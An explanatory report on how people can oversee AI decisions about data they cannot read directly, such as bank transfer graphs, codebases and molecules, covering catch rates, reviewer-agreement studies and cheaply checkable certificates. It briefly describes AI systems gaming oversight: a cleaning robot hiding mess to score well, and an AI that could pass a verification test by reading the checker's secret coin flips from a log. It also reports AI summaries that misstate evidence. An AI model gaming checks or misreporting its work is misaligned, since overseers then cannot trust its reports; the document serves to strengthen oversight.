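# Human oversight of AI decisions on structured data people cannot inspect directly

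## Why some evidence cannot be read directly

Human oversight of an AI decision means that a person can examine the decision, notice when it is wrong and change the outcome. When the decision rests on a letter or a short contract, the person can read the same text the system used. This does not work for structured data, whose meaning lies in the relations among many parts. Examples include transfers between bank accounts, traffic on a company's computer network, the atoms of a molecule, the files of a large program and the suppliers behind a product. AI systems now make or recommend decisions based on all of these, and the people responsible for the decisions often have no practical way to examine the evidence themselves.

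A bank with invented numbers will serve as a hypothetical example throughout. Its monitoring software raises 10,000 alerts a month, each a warning that a customer may be laundering money. Each alert concerns about 2,000 accounts and 10,000 transfers among them. An AI system closes 9,500 of the alerts, which nobody looks at again, and escalates the other 500 to human investigators.

The bank's accounts and transfers form a graph, which in mathematics is a set of things (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Here the accounts are nodes and the transfers are edges. The atoms and bonds in a molecule also form a graph, as do the functions in a codebase and the calls between them.

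### What AI systems decide in 2026

Real banks resemble the invented one. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, includes case studies from four banks. One global bank runs an AI platform over more than a billion transactions a month and passes risk scores to its analysts. A regional bank plans to have AI agents write investigation reports. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, Crosman (2026) reports the Omaha bank FNBO's claim that agents halve the time it needs to research an alert.

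Humans usually make the final decision in these arrangements, but only on the cases that reach them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Singapore bank OCBC that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A machine-learning model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and a team of three analysts can investigate about 100. For at least 99.5% of cases, a low score is therefore effectively the decision, unless another of the bank's controls flags the customer.

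In *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report that Google's triage agent has investigated over five million network security alerts, and that it takes 60 seconds to do work that typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. Customers can use the agent to close alerts automatically. Another Google agent works on the software supply chain, the outside packages that programmers use to build a program. It compared Google's detection rules with a recent attack that came in through one such package, and found that the rules flagged the middle of the attack but missed the entry point and the final outgoing connection. A supply chain of physical goods has the same structure, with firms in place of packages.

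Programming has gone furthest in handing work to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Anthropic also says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise in this sense without understanding the result.

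In drug discovery, the agent in *El Agente Fármaco* (2026) generates candidate molecules and sends a shortlist to a second AI model, which predicts how strongly each will bind to a target protein. *MoLRSI* (2026) tested compounds in the laboratory, where 17 of the 107 its agent selected stopped the growth of a common bacterium at the chosen concentration, compared with 21 of the 241 that experts selected. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference, and the two groups may not have gone through the same laboratory procedures.

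### Three obstacles to inspection

The most obvious obstacle is quantity. A transfer is easy to understand because it consists of a date, an amount and two account numbers. But at two seconds each, reading the 10,000 transfers behind one alert takes five and a half hours. Doing this for all 9,500 closed alerts would take about 53,000 hours a month, or some 330 people working full time, and no bank pays for that. In PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026), the head of a compliance software company estimates that resolving one false alarm costs between $10 and $30. Even if the estimate is well off, that pays for only a short look at selected records.

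Codebases have the same problem. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes anything an expert could not follow. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human review comments per line fell. This trend alone is weak evidence, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code, but people inside the laboratories also describe less human review. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

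Sometimes a reviewer could read every item and still miss what matters, because the pattern appears only across several items. Suppose account A pays B, B pays C, C pays D, and D pays A. Each transfer is ordinary, but the money has returned to A looking like business income. If each of the 2,000 accounts in the bank's graph sends five transfers, the graph contains 2,000 × 5⁴, or 1.25 million, chains of four successive transfers, and any of them might end where it began. In a list sorted by date, the four transfers would be hundreds of rows apart, and experimenters can measure the limits of people's ability to follow such chains. In one of the HKMA case studies, a digital bank found the same unknown person in the identity photographs of several supposedly unrelated account holders. Somebody checking one application at a time had little chance of noticing this.

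A computer finds payment loops quickly, and a person can then confirm from four lines that a loop exists, though whether it is criminal is a separate question. No comparably short evidence can confirm that a graph contains no loop. This matters for the bank because its AI closes 9,500 alerts a month on the grounds that something is absent.

Some questions cannot be answered by reading the data, however carefully. A chemist can take in the whole structure of a small candidate drug in a minute and still not know whether it binds to its target, because binding has to be measured. AI predictions are at best a partial substitute for measurement. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews outside tests in which Boltz-2, a widely used model that predicts how a molecule sits in a protein and how tightly it binds, picked out working compounds better than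 older docking software did. But its predictions hardly changed when researchers altered the part of the protein where the molecule attaches, and for one class of drugs, molecular glues, they had zero or negative correlation on four of six targets.

A second model does not settle whether a prediction is correct. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) compared Boltz-2 with a model that uses only the drug molecules as input, and their predictions agreed well for one of four proteins.

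Most designs can fail laboratory tests even when the design process is going well. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of genetic material meant to stick to a chosen protein, and revised their designs after each round of tests. Against the protein myoglobin, 10.2% of the new designs bound in the first round, 3.7% in the second and 33.5% in the third. The dip came when the researchers began to screen out strands that stuck to the test material instead of the protein, so the measurement also needed checking.

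The bank has this problem too. Its transfer graph shows where money went but not whether the money came from a crime, which the police may be able to establish.

### Errors, base rates and catch rates

Showing that an AI decision is wrong requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the AI and the reviewer. Such answers are scarcer than they might seem. Zhang and colleagues took their ground truth from police seizure orders and from cases confirmed by the bank's own analysts. The seizure orders come from outside the bank. The confirmations are less independent, as is the headline result that 89% of the system's alerts were real mules, because the analysts saw the AI's score and written explanation when they confirmed cases. Undetected mules count as innocent customers in any such data.

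For the invented bank the ground truth can be stipulated. Say that 200 of the 10,000 alerts involve real laundering, and that the AI's decisions fall out like this:

| | Laundering | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 140 | 360 | 500 |
| Closed | 60 | 9,440 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 360 innocent customers the AI escalated are false positives, and the 60 launderers whose alerts it closed are false negatives. Investigators will eventually clear the 360 customers, at an estimated cost of $3,600 to $10,800 a month, as calculated above, but nobody will find the 60 launderers.

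The base rate is the share of alerts that involve laundering, here 2%. When it is low, a poor system can still have high accuracy. The bank's AI is right 95.8% of the time, but a system that closed all 10,000 alerts unread would be right 98% of the time. Because scores depend on the base rate, a score from one mix of cases does not carry over to another. At OCBC, 77% of the customers with a confirmed label were mules, a far higher share than among OCBC's customers overall. The researchers had to add unlabeled customers to the training data to lower it.

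Low base rates also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Someone who approves every closed alert without opening it agrees with the ground truth 99.4% of the time. The useful measure is the catch rate, the share of the AI's real errors that a reviewer notices when shown them. Someone who approves everything has a catch rate of zero. A reviewer who examines the 60 wrongly closed alerts and objects to 15 has a catch rate of 25% for false negatives.

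### Why reading the AI's summary is not a check

When people cannot read the evidence themselves, they can have the AI explain its decision, but the explanation will not reveal what the AI missed in the data. Suppose the bank's system writes a paragraph for each alert it closes, saying that payments follow a regular supplier pattern, with no circular flows and no links to accounts under investigation. A reviewer can read this in a minute and will catch some mistakes, such as a conclusion that contradicts the stated facts or a misapplied bank policy. But if the system overlooked a loop, it would still have written "no circular flows", so the reviewer could not detect the error from the paragraph. To check, the reviewer has to go back to the transfers, for instance by running a separate search for loops.

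OCBC's system shows how much information can be lost when a model's score is explained in a readable paragraph. The model uses 280 features of a customer. A standard attribution method estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and a language model turns the ten largest contributions into a narrative. Across 400 customers, the 15 most influential features made up about 46% of the total attribution. The top ten for a particular customer may account for more than that, but the narrative still omits much of what affected the score. It can also be wrong about the ten contributions it includes. Zhang and colleagues found that the language models they tried exaggerated contributions, occasionally tenfold, and misread the ratio of money in to money out. The language model they chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

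The analysts liked the narratives and said they made triage less effort, which is useful. But the narratives were tested on only 20 alerts, all for confirmed mules, so the test could not have shown whether a narrative helps an analyst notice that the model has flagged the wrong person.

Errors can also enter before anyone writes a summary. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 security alerts to language models under five common ways of organizing their work. The models had to search the network's records and close or escalate each alert. They missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the real attacks. When a model's searches found nothing, it tended to treat that as a reason to close the alert, and four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts in such cases. A summary of those investigations could have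 accurately said "No related activity found" even though the attacks were real. Asking the model to review its own conclusion made the results worse. One review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

A redesigned system, in which separate models challenge and judge each proposed decision, missed only 3.1%, so the failure is not inevitable. But all the alerts came from a single four-day scenario, and two web-server rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other networks. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem in money-laundering work, where a language model that reasoned without retrieving evidence did worse than ordinary machine learning.

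### Scalable oversight

AI researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a problem of limited time for human evaluation, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's designers would like to train it on how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. They rely instead on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and a robot can score well on those by hiding the mess.

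Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave "scalable oversight" its usual current meaning in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, which describes it as the supervision of "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". In this sense, the supervisor lacks ability as well as time. The bank has both problems, since its reviewers could not read 10,000 transfers per alert and would probably miss the loop if they did.

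Bowman and colleagues also ran a small experiment. One group had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, with help from an unreliable AI assistant. Another group answered specialist exam questions with the same help. The assisted participants beat the AI alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unassisted scores by up to 36. The results are encouraging for cases where there is too much evidence to read, but they rest on four people per task and 100 questions. The material was also ordinary prose, which participants could judge once the assistant had pointed them to it, as they could not do with a molecule.

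In more recent theory, the supervisor does not need to be able to do the work being checked. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a weak verifier, either a person or a smaller AI model, who must check the output of a much stronger system. In its main example, the system reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. The verifier only has to tell a right answer from a wrong one, with a fraction of the effort of doing the work. However, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

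Whoever oversees the bank's AI should first measure how many of its errors reviewers already catch unaided, because without that baseline nobody can tell whether later additions help. The easiest improvement to try next is to require the AI to provide evidence that a person can verify quickly, such as the four transfers that form a loop. After that, the bank can try diagrams, explanations and AI critics, and then split the decision into questions small enough for people to judge. If reviewers still cannot tell who is right, two AI models can argue the case before them. Most of the 9,500 closed alerts will go unexamined whatever the bank does, so it also needs spot checks to estimate how many are wrong, and it has to test the whole process on cases where it already knows the answer.

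## Measuring how well reviewers judge this data unaided

A reviewer's approval carries information only if the reviewer would probably have objected to a wrong decision. Suppose someone at the bank reviews all 9,500 closed alerts, of which 60, or one in 158, are wrong. She catches 25% of the wrong closures and mistakenly objects to 2% of the right ones. She approves 45 wrong closures and about 9,250 right ones, so one approved closure in 207 is wrong. After 9,500 reviews, the bank can trust an approved closure only slightly more than before. If she caught 90% of the wrong closures, about one approved closure in 1,500 would be wrong.

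The bank cannot tell a good reviewer from a poor one by watching them work. A reviewer with a catch rate of 25% approves 97.9% of the cases she sees, and one with a catch rate of 90% approves 97.4%. To tell them apart, the bank has to give its reviewers cases whose answers it already knows.

### Running the test

The hardest part is finding those cases. The bank has some from police seizures and convictions, and it can make more by planting errors, such as by adding a four-account payment loop to an innocent customer's records. The bank knows the answer to a planted case for certain. But planted cases cover only the kinds of laundering that its staff thought of, and they may be easier to spot than laundering that someone is trying to hide.

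Wrong closures have to be much more common in the test than in daily work, because a random sample of 200 closed alerts would contain only one or two. Including more of them makes the measured catch rate more precise. If reviewers catch 25% of 60 wrong closures, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 16% to 37%. With only 12 wrong closures, the interval for the same catch rate is 9% to 53%, which is too wide to be much use. The test must also include correct closures so the bank can measure how often reviewers object without cause.

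People who notice that a test is full of errors will look harder than usual. The bank can avoid this by mixing the test cases into the ordinary queue a few at a time. Reviewers should also have no more time per alert than they get at work, since a catch rate measured at 40 minutes an alert does not apply to someone who has four minutes.

At least two reviewers judge each case without conferring. They see the records and the AI's decision, but not its explanation, and they have no software that searches for loops. Each reviewer approves, objects or answers "unsure", and names the transfers behind any objection, because someone who objects to a wrong closure for an irrelevant reason has not caught the error. Some weeks later, the reviewers judge some of the cases again in a different order, which shows how often they repeat their earlier judgments.

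Someone then has to read through the disagreements, because many may not matter. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 questions about patients with a blood cancer. Among the cases that went to adjudication, 39.2% of the disagreements were between interchangeable answers, 36.4% made no clinical difference, and 8.4% were clinically significant.

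### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge the same 200 closed alerts:

| | B objects | B approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A objects | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| A approves | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 8 + 168 = 176 alerts, or 88%. This sounds good, but each of them approves 90% of the alerts. If they approved at that rate without looking at the records, both would approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would object 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the reviewers actually cover:

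κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* follows the convention of calling agreement slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. Fleiss' kappa is a variant for more than two reviewers.

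Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If A and B each objected to half of the alerts and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. In the myeloma study, the experts agreed 75.0% of the time on one group of 40 questions, but kappa was only 0.34, largely because 72.5% of the answers were "False". On another group they agreed 74.6% of the time, and kappa was 0.60. A bank should therefore keep the full table as well as kappa.

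High agreement does not show that reviewers are right. If A and B both overlook payment loops, they will agree about every alert that contains one. Disagreement is more informative, provided the question has one right answer. A and B gave opposite verdicts on 24 alerts, so at least 24 of their verdicts were wrong, which puts their average error rate at 6% or more. Similarly, a reviewer who reverses 20% of their verdicts when judging the same alerts again must have been wrong at least 10% of the time across both rounds.

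Low scores in the experiments below mean different things, because many questions about structured data have no agreed right answer, or none that anybody can look up. The experimenters knew the answers for graphs and code, so they could count mistakes, but for molecules they could mostly measure only whether experts agreed.

### Reading graphs by eye

Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, tested how large a graph people can follow when it is drawn with dots for nodes and lines for edges. They showed 42 drawings to 22 people with a background in computer science. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. Each drawing had two orange nodes, and participants had to find the shortest path between them and count the nodes along it. They could also answer "unsure".

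Participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a graph with two edges per node had 100 nodes. That threshold fell to 75 nodes with four edges per node, and to 50 with six. On the densest graphs with 75 or more nodes, they were right about one time in six, roughly what guessing would achieve, since the correct answers ranged from one to six.

The bank's graph has 2,000 nodes, more than eleven times as many as the largest graph in the experiment, and five edges per node. The bank's reviewers also have a harder task because nobody has colored the accounts where a suspicious path begins and ends, but they can use dates and amounts to help rule out paths.

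The researchers also recorded pupil size and brain activity. Most of these signs of mental effort rose as the task became harder and then fell, probably because participants had given up. The analysis excluded trials answered "unsure", so some people apparently stopped trying but still gave a number. On the densest graphs, participants did not take longer as the number of nodes grew. A bank therefore cannot assume that a reviewer who works at a steady pace and gives definite verdicts has followed the evidence.

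The exact thresholds are uncertain because the experiment used one family of computer-generated graphs, with two examples for each combination of size and density. Participants also could not use the mouse to highlight a node's neighbors, and interactive tools like this might let people handle much larger graphs.

Earlier research provides little of the missing evidence. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 experiments on graph drawings and found that three quarters used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Of the 24 experiments with more than 500 nodes, 20 evaluated tools that let participants pull out a small part of the graph, so they show little about how much a person can take in at once.

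### Finding defects in code

Code review has better evidence because an experimenter can plant a defect in a program and know where it is. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. The participants did not know that two of the files each contained a defect. In one, a shop's discount function left out customers at membership level 2. In the other, a missing line caused the program to double the shipping cost to Britain.

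Of the 106 participants, 52 found the discount defect and 50 found the shipping defect. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. The five files totaled about 250 lines, far fewer than the codebases that AI systems now change. The participants were also fairly diligent, since the researchers excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the task.

The order of the files affected how often participants found the discount defect. When the file containing it came first, 34 of 56 participants found it, but when it came last, only 18 of 50 did, so the odds of finding it were 64% lower. The shipping defect showed a weaker trend in the same direction, which could have been chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, but about three quarters said that position had not affected whether they found the defects. In the bank's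 test, each reviewer should get the accounts in a different order, so that the same ones do not always come last.

What reviewers look for matters even more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants, most of them working software engineers, a code change with two security weaknesses. The program exposed sensitive user data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly. Some participants received no special instructions, while others were told that the researchers were interested in security. Two more groups also received a checklist, either a general one or a short one written for this change.

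| Instructions | Found the exposed data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

One sentence of instruction raised the share of reviewers who found the exposed data from 3% to 46%. The checklists made no significant difference beyond that. The uninstructed group had only 33 people, so the true share there could be as high as about 15%, but the gap is still too large to be due to chance. Adding a second uninstructed reviewer would only raise the chance of finding the problem from 3% to about 6%, assuming the two work independently.

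Some of the uninstructed participants checked the code's structure and readability. One who missed the weak password protection wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". The bank's reviewers might similarly assume that its fraud department will do a separate check. The bank should test reviewers with the instructions they get at work. If it then changes those instructions, it should count mistaken objections as well as the problems reviewers catch, because people who expect problems may also see them where there are none.

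Even with clear instructions, more than half of the developers missed the exposed data. AI help does not necessarily solve this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), a study of 29 developers, starting from a ChatGPT review helped participants find more minor issues but did not increase the number of serious ones they found.

Larger changes seem to get less attention per file. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, going from two files to ten roughly halves the odds.

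It is less clear how many defects reviewers miss as a result. Rahman and colleagues checked whether each file was later part of a bug fix. This happened to 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, a small difference. Pull requests with around ten files did best on this measure, while very small and very large ones did worse. A later bug fix is only weak evidence of a missed defect, since more than half of all the files had one. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on code that is already difficult. The number of comments is therefore poor evidence that a review worked.

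Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 pull requests from popular Java projects and found that only 26,685, or 12%, had a review comment from a human. Reviewers may have read some of the others carefully and found nothing to say, but the record doesn't separate those from pull requests whose files nobody opened.

Defects that involve several distant parts of a program are especially hard to find, according to research covered in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). Reviewers with greater working memory are better at finding them. A payment loop spread over four accounts is a similar problem, so the bank's reviewers probably catch such loops at a lower rate than the average for bugs confined to a few lines.

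### Chemists' judgments of molecules

Drug companies regularly ask medicinal chemists to remove unpromising compounds from long lists. In 2002 Pharmacia used such a review to test its chemists. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes how the company divided about 22,000 compounds into 11 lists and secretly added the same 250 compounds to each. A senior chemist had already rejected all 250. The 13 chemists who reviewed the lists were not very consistent in which compounds they rejected. The hidden repeats are a good model for the bank, but the senior chemist's opinion was not ground truth, so the experiment could not show who was right.

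Later studies measured the inconsistency in more detail. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to choose promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules. Two chemists' selections scored 0.28 on average on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, which is not comparable with kappa. When chemists saw molecules again in a later batch, their choices scored 0.52 against their own earlier ones. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the molecules, and they rejected most of those.

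Some of this disagreement came from different standards for acceptance. One chemist accepted 7% of the molecules and another 97%. Chemists who said they were picking only the best accepted 13% on average, while those who said they were excluding only the worst accepted 61%. A bank can remove this source of disagreement by telling reviewers how much suspicion justifies an objection.

Reviewers also answered more consistently when the question was simpler. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, showed chemists at Novartis two molecules at a time and asked which they would rather pursue. In two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, everyone judged the same 200 pairs plus 20 repeats. Agreement between chemists had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Chemists' agreement with their own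 earlier choices had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.60 in both rounds. Choung and colleagues think comparing two molecules works better than rating them one by one, because people who rate a series tend to anchor on an initial value, but they did not test the two formats side by side.

Reviewers may also be unable to explain how they reached a judgment. Kutchukian and colleagues built statistical models that predicted each chemist's selections, usually from only one or two properties of the molecules. The chemists reported using about eight. For one chemist, the best predictor was the size of the molecule, which that chemist had not mentioned. The models may have missed subtler considerations, although in simulations they could detect at least four properties. A written reason for approving an AI's decision is therefore not reliable evidence of what the reviewer checked.

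These results don't prove that the chemists judged badly. Kutchukian and colleagues point out that several different drugs can work against the same target, and that a chemist may sensibly choose molecules that suit their own skills. Two chemists can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Laboratory results would be needed to show whose choices were better, but these studies compared opinions only with each other.

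Experts also disagree about questions that a laboratory could settle. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026), at least three experts rated each of 148 items in a comparison of ways to make complicated molecules. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings of feasibility was 0.23. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it also accounts for how far apart ratings are. Agreement on elegance, which is a matter of taste, was lower still, at 0.13. Because a synthesis either works or fails, at least some of the feasibility ratings must have been badly wrong.

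Chemists may not be able to recognize AI proposals by sight either. *From Benchmark to Bench* gave four chemists 12 pairs of similar molecules, each consisting of an AI proposal and a known compound that the AI had not seen. None of the four identified the AI's molecule significantly more often than chance. The test was small, so a chemist needed at least 10 correct answers out of 12 to reach significance. It also did not assess whether the AI's molecules were any good. Still, a company should not count on its chemists to notice that a molecule looks machine-made and examine it more closely.

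### Alerts about intrusions and money laundering

Figures on alert review usually give the yield, which is the share of alerts that investigators confirm, or the share they dismiss as false alarms, and neither is a catch rate. In the invented bank, 140 of the 500 escalated alerts involve laundering, so the yield is 28%. It would still be 28% if the closed alerts contained 600 launderers instead of 60.

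A low yield can also result from investigators missing real cases. If they recognized only half of the 140, the bank would record 70 confirmed alerts and a yield of 14%. Its managers would probably mistake the missed cases for false alarms, conclude that the AI was raising too many, and make it escalate less.

In money-laundering work, the main difficulty is the lack of ground truth. When investigators confirm an alert, they typically file a suspicious activity report with the authorities, but this records only a suspicion, and the bank may never learn whether there was a crime. If the investigators had already seen the AI's score, as at OCBC, a test that uses their confirmations as the correct answers would partly measure how closely reviewers follow the AI.

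Security teams are in a better position, because they can stage an attack on their own network and know which alerts it caused. They could also use labeled collections such as the one Tsegai and colleagues gave to language models, but an analyst could score well on that collection just by learning to recognize two detection rules. Attacks also make up nearly a fifth of the collection, and an analyst who closes false alarms all day is likely to be less vigilant than one who sees an attack every few minutes.

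Such a test is practical. At 30 minutes per alert, the time Google gives for a typical investigation, two analysts would need a combined 200 hours to judge 200 alerts each. Without the test, an organization knows how many alerts its staff handle and how many they confirm, but not how many attacks or money launderers they would miss.

### Tracing documents at customs

Customs officers have to judge supply chains from documents about places they cannot see. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a US law in force since June 2022, bars imports of goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list, on the presumption that they involve forced labor. An importer whose shipment is stopped can try to show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or to a listed company. For a cotton shirt, this means providing orders, invoices, payment records, shipping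 papers and production records for every stage from the farm to the sewing factory.

An officer can find real errors in such a file, such as a missing stage, a delivery dated before its order, or a spinning mill that sold 120 tons of yarn after buying only 100 tons of cotton. But a complete and consistent file does not prove that the cotton in the container is the cotton in the documents. The mill could have bought cotton from two regions, mixed it and kept papers for only one. Laboratory tests of the fiber or visits to the factories could provide independent evidence, though both have limits.

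US Customs and Border Protection publishes counts of the shipments it has stopped, released and denied entry under the law. Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these counts, because a released shipment may have been free of forced labor or may have had papers good enough to hide forced labor. To measure how well officers judge tracing documents, the agency would need files on goods whose true origins it had established by other means, or files in which it had planted a false link.

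Because of this uncertainty, the law bars goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that no forced labor was involved. The bank's AI has the opposite default and closes an alert when it finds nothing suspicious.

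## Asking the AI for evidence that is cheap to check

If reviewers miss too many errors unaided, the bank can ask its AI for evidence that is easier to check, such as the four transfers that form a payment loop. Computer scientists call this a certificate, meaning extra evidence that lets a much weaker checker confirm an answer. The checker doesn't need to trust the AI or know how it found the loop, because four transfers that do not form a loop will fail the check.

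### Certificates for graphs

The simplest certificate is a path. If the AI claims that money could have traveled from one account to another, it lists a chain of transfers. The checker confirms that each transfer exists, starts where the previous one ended, and happened after it.

Some questions have a certificate for either answer. Suppose the 2,000 accounts belong to an online marketplace, and the AI is asked whether they split into buyers and sellers, with every transfer joining a buyer to a seller. If they do, the certificate gives each account one of two colors, and a short program confirms that all 10,000 transfers join accounts of different colors. If they don't, the certificate is a loop with an odd number of accounts, such as three accounts that all trade with each other. Colors must alternate around a loop, so an odd loop always leaves two neighbors with the same color. Every graph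 has either a valid two-coloring or an odd loop, so the right answer always has a certificate.

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, use a certificate that would suit investigators better. Suppose the bank wants to know how much money could have passed from a suspect's account to an account abroad, and the AI answers $50,000. The certificate has two halves:

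- **At least $50,000.** The AI assigns an amount to each transfer, no larger than the transfer itself. In total $50,000 leaves the suspect and $50,000 arrives abroad, and every account in between passes on exactly what it received.
- **At most $50,000.** The AI names a group of accounts that includes the suspect's but not the foreign one. All transfers from this group to accounts outside it add up to $50,000, and any money that went abroad must have been among them.

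A program can check both halves with simple addition. The second half shows that something did not happen, which is what the bank needs when it closes an alert. That half covers only transfers in the bank's records, so the suspect could still have carried cash.

AI systems cannot always produce the certificates people ask for. Shu and colleagues gave ten language models 36 tasks that each required one certificate, with ten minutes per task. The best two, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude 5 Opus, succeeded on 24. On a subset of 18 tasks, Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 when it could not write and run code. Failed attempts are relatively harmless because the checker rejects them. Stronger models have come out since the study, but a bank would still need a procedure for alerts that arrive without a valid certificate.

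### What this means for closed alerts

The AI can prove that a loop exists by showing it, but proving that there is no suspicious loop is harder. If the graph contained no loops at all, the AI could number the accounts so that every transfer goes from a lower number to a higher one, which would make it impossible for money to return to where it started. A program could instantly check the list of 2,000 numbered accounts. However, this method fails on real payments because they contain many innocent loops, such as when a bakery pays a mill, the mill pays its driver, and the driver buys bread from the bakery.

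When the AI closes an alert, it therefore claims that none of the loops is suspicious. The bank could define a suspicious loop precisely, for instance as four transfers within ten days, each within 5% of the previous amount. A program could then check all 1.25 million chains of four transfers, so nobody would have to rely on the AI.

For other precise definitions of "suspicious", an exhaustive search takes too long. Suppose investigators ask whether any loop passes through each of 50 suspect accounts exactly once. If one exists, that loop is the certificate. To show that none exists, an exhaustive search would have to rule out more than 10⁶² possible orders, and nobody knows a short certificate that works in every such case. If "suspicious" means whatever an experienced investigator would find suspicious, the claim that there is nothing suspicious has no certificate of this kind.

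The bank should therefore treat its two groups of alerts differently. It can require a certificate for each of the 500 escalated alerts wherever the AI's reason allows one. For the 9,500 closed alerts, it can write down the patterns it knows how to define and have a separate program search for them. If 25 of the 60 wrongly closed alerts contain a loop that meets the definition, the program will find all 25, but the other 35 will still go unnoticed.

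The program should also record which accounts and dates each search covered, because a search of the wrong week comes back empty too.

### Proving that two graphs differ

Sometimes a checker can confirm that something is absent by asking the AI questions. Suppose the police have broken up a laundering ring of 40 accounts. The bank's AI looks at another 40 accounts and says that they are not the same scheme under new account numbers. If the schemes were the same, a list pairing each old account with a new one would prove it. Shu and colleagues note that no general certificate is known for the claim that two graphs differ, but the following test works:

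1. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker gives the accounts in that graph random new labels and leaves the transfers between them as they were.
3. The checker shows the AI the relabeled graph and asks which of the two it came from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin flip and new labels each time.

If the graphs have different structures, a capable AI can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the relabeled graph could equally have come from either, so the AI can only guess. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Shu and colleagues use 24 rounds, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 17 million.

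The checker never has to compare the graphs, but the coin flips must stay secret, because an AI that could read them in a log file would pass every time. Passing also proves very little about the customers. A copy of the ring with one extra account has a different structure, so the AI could pass the test honestly while missing an obvious copy.

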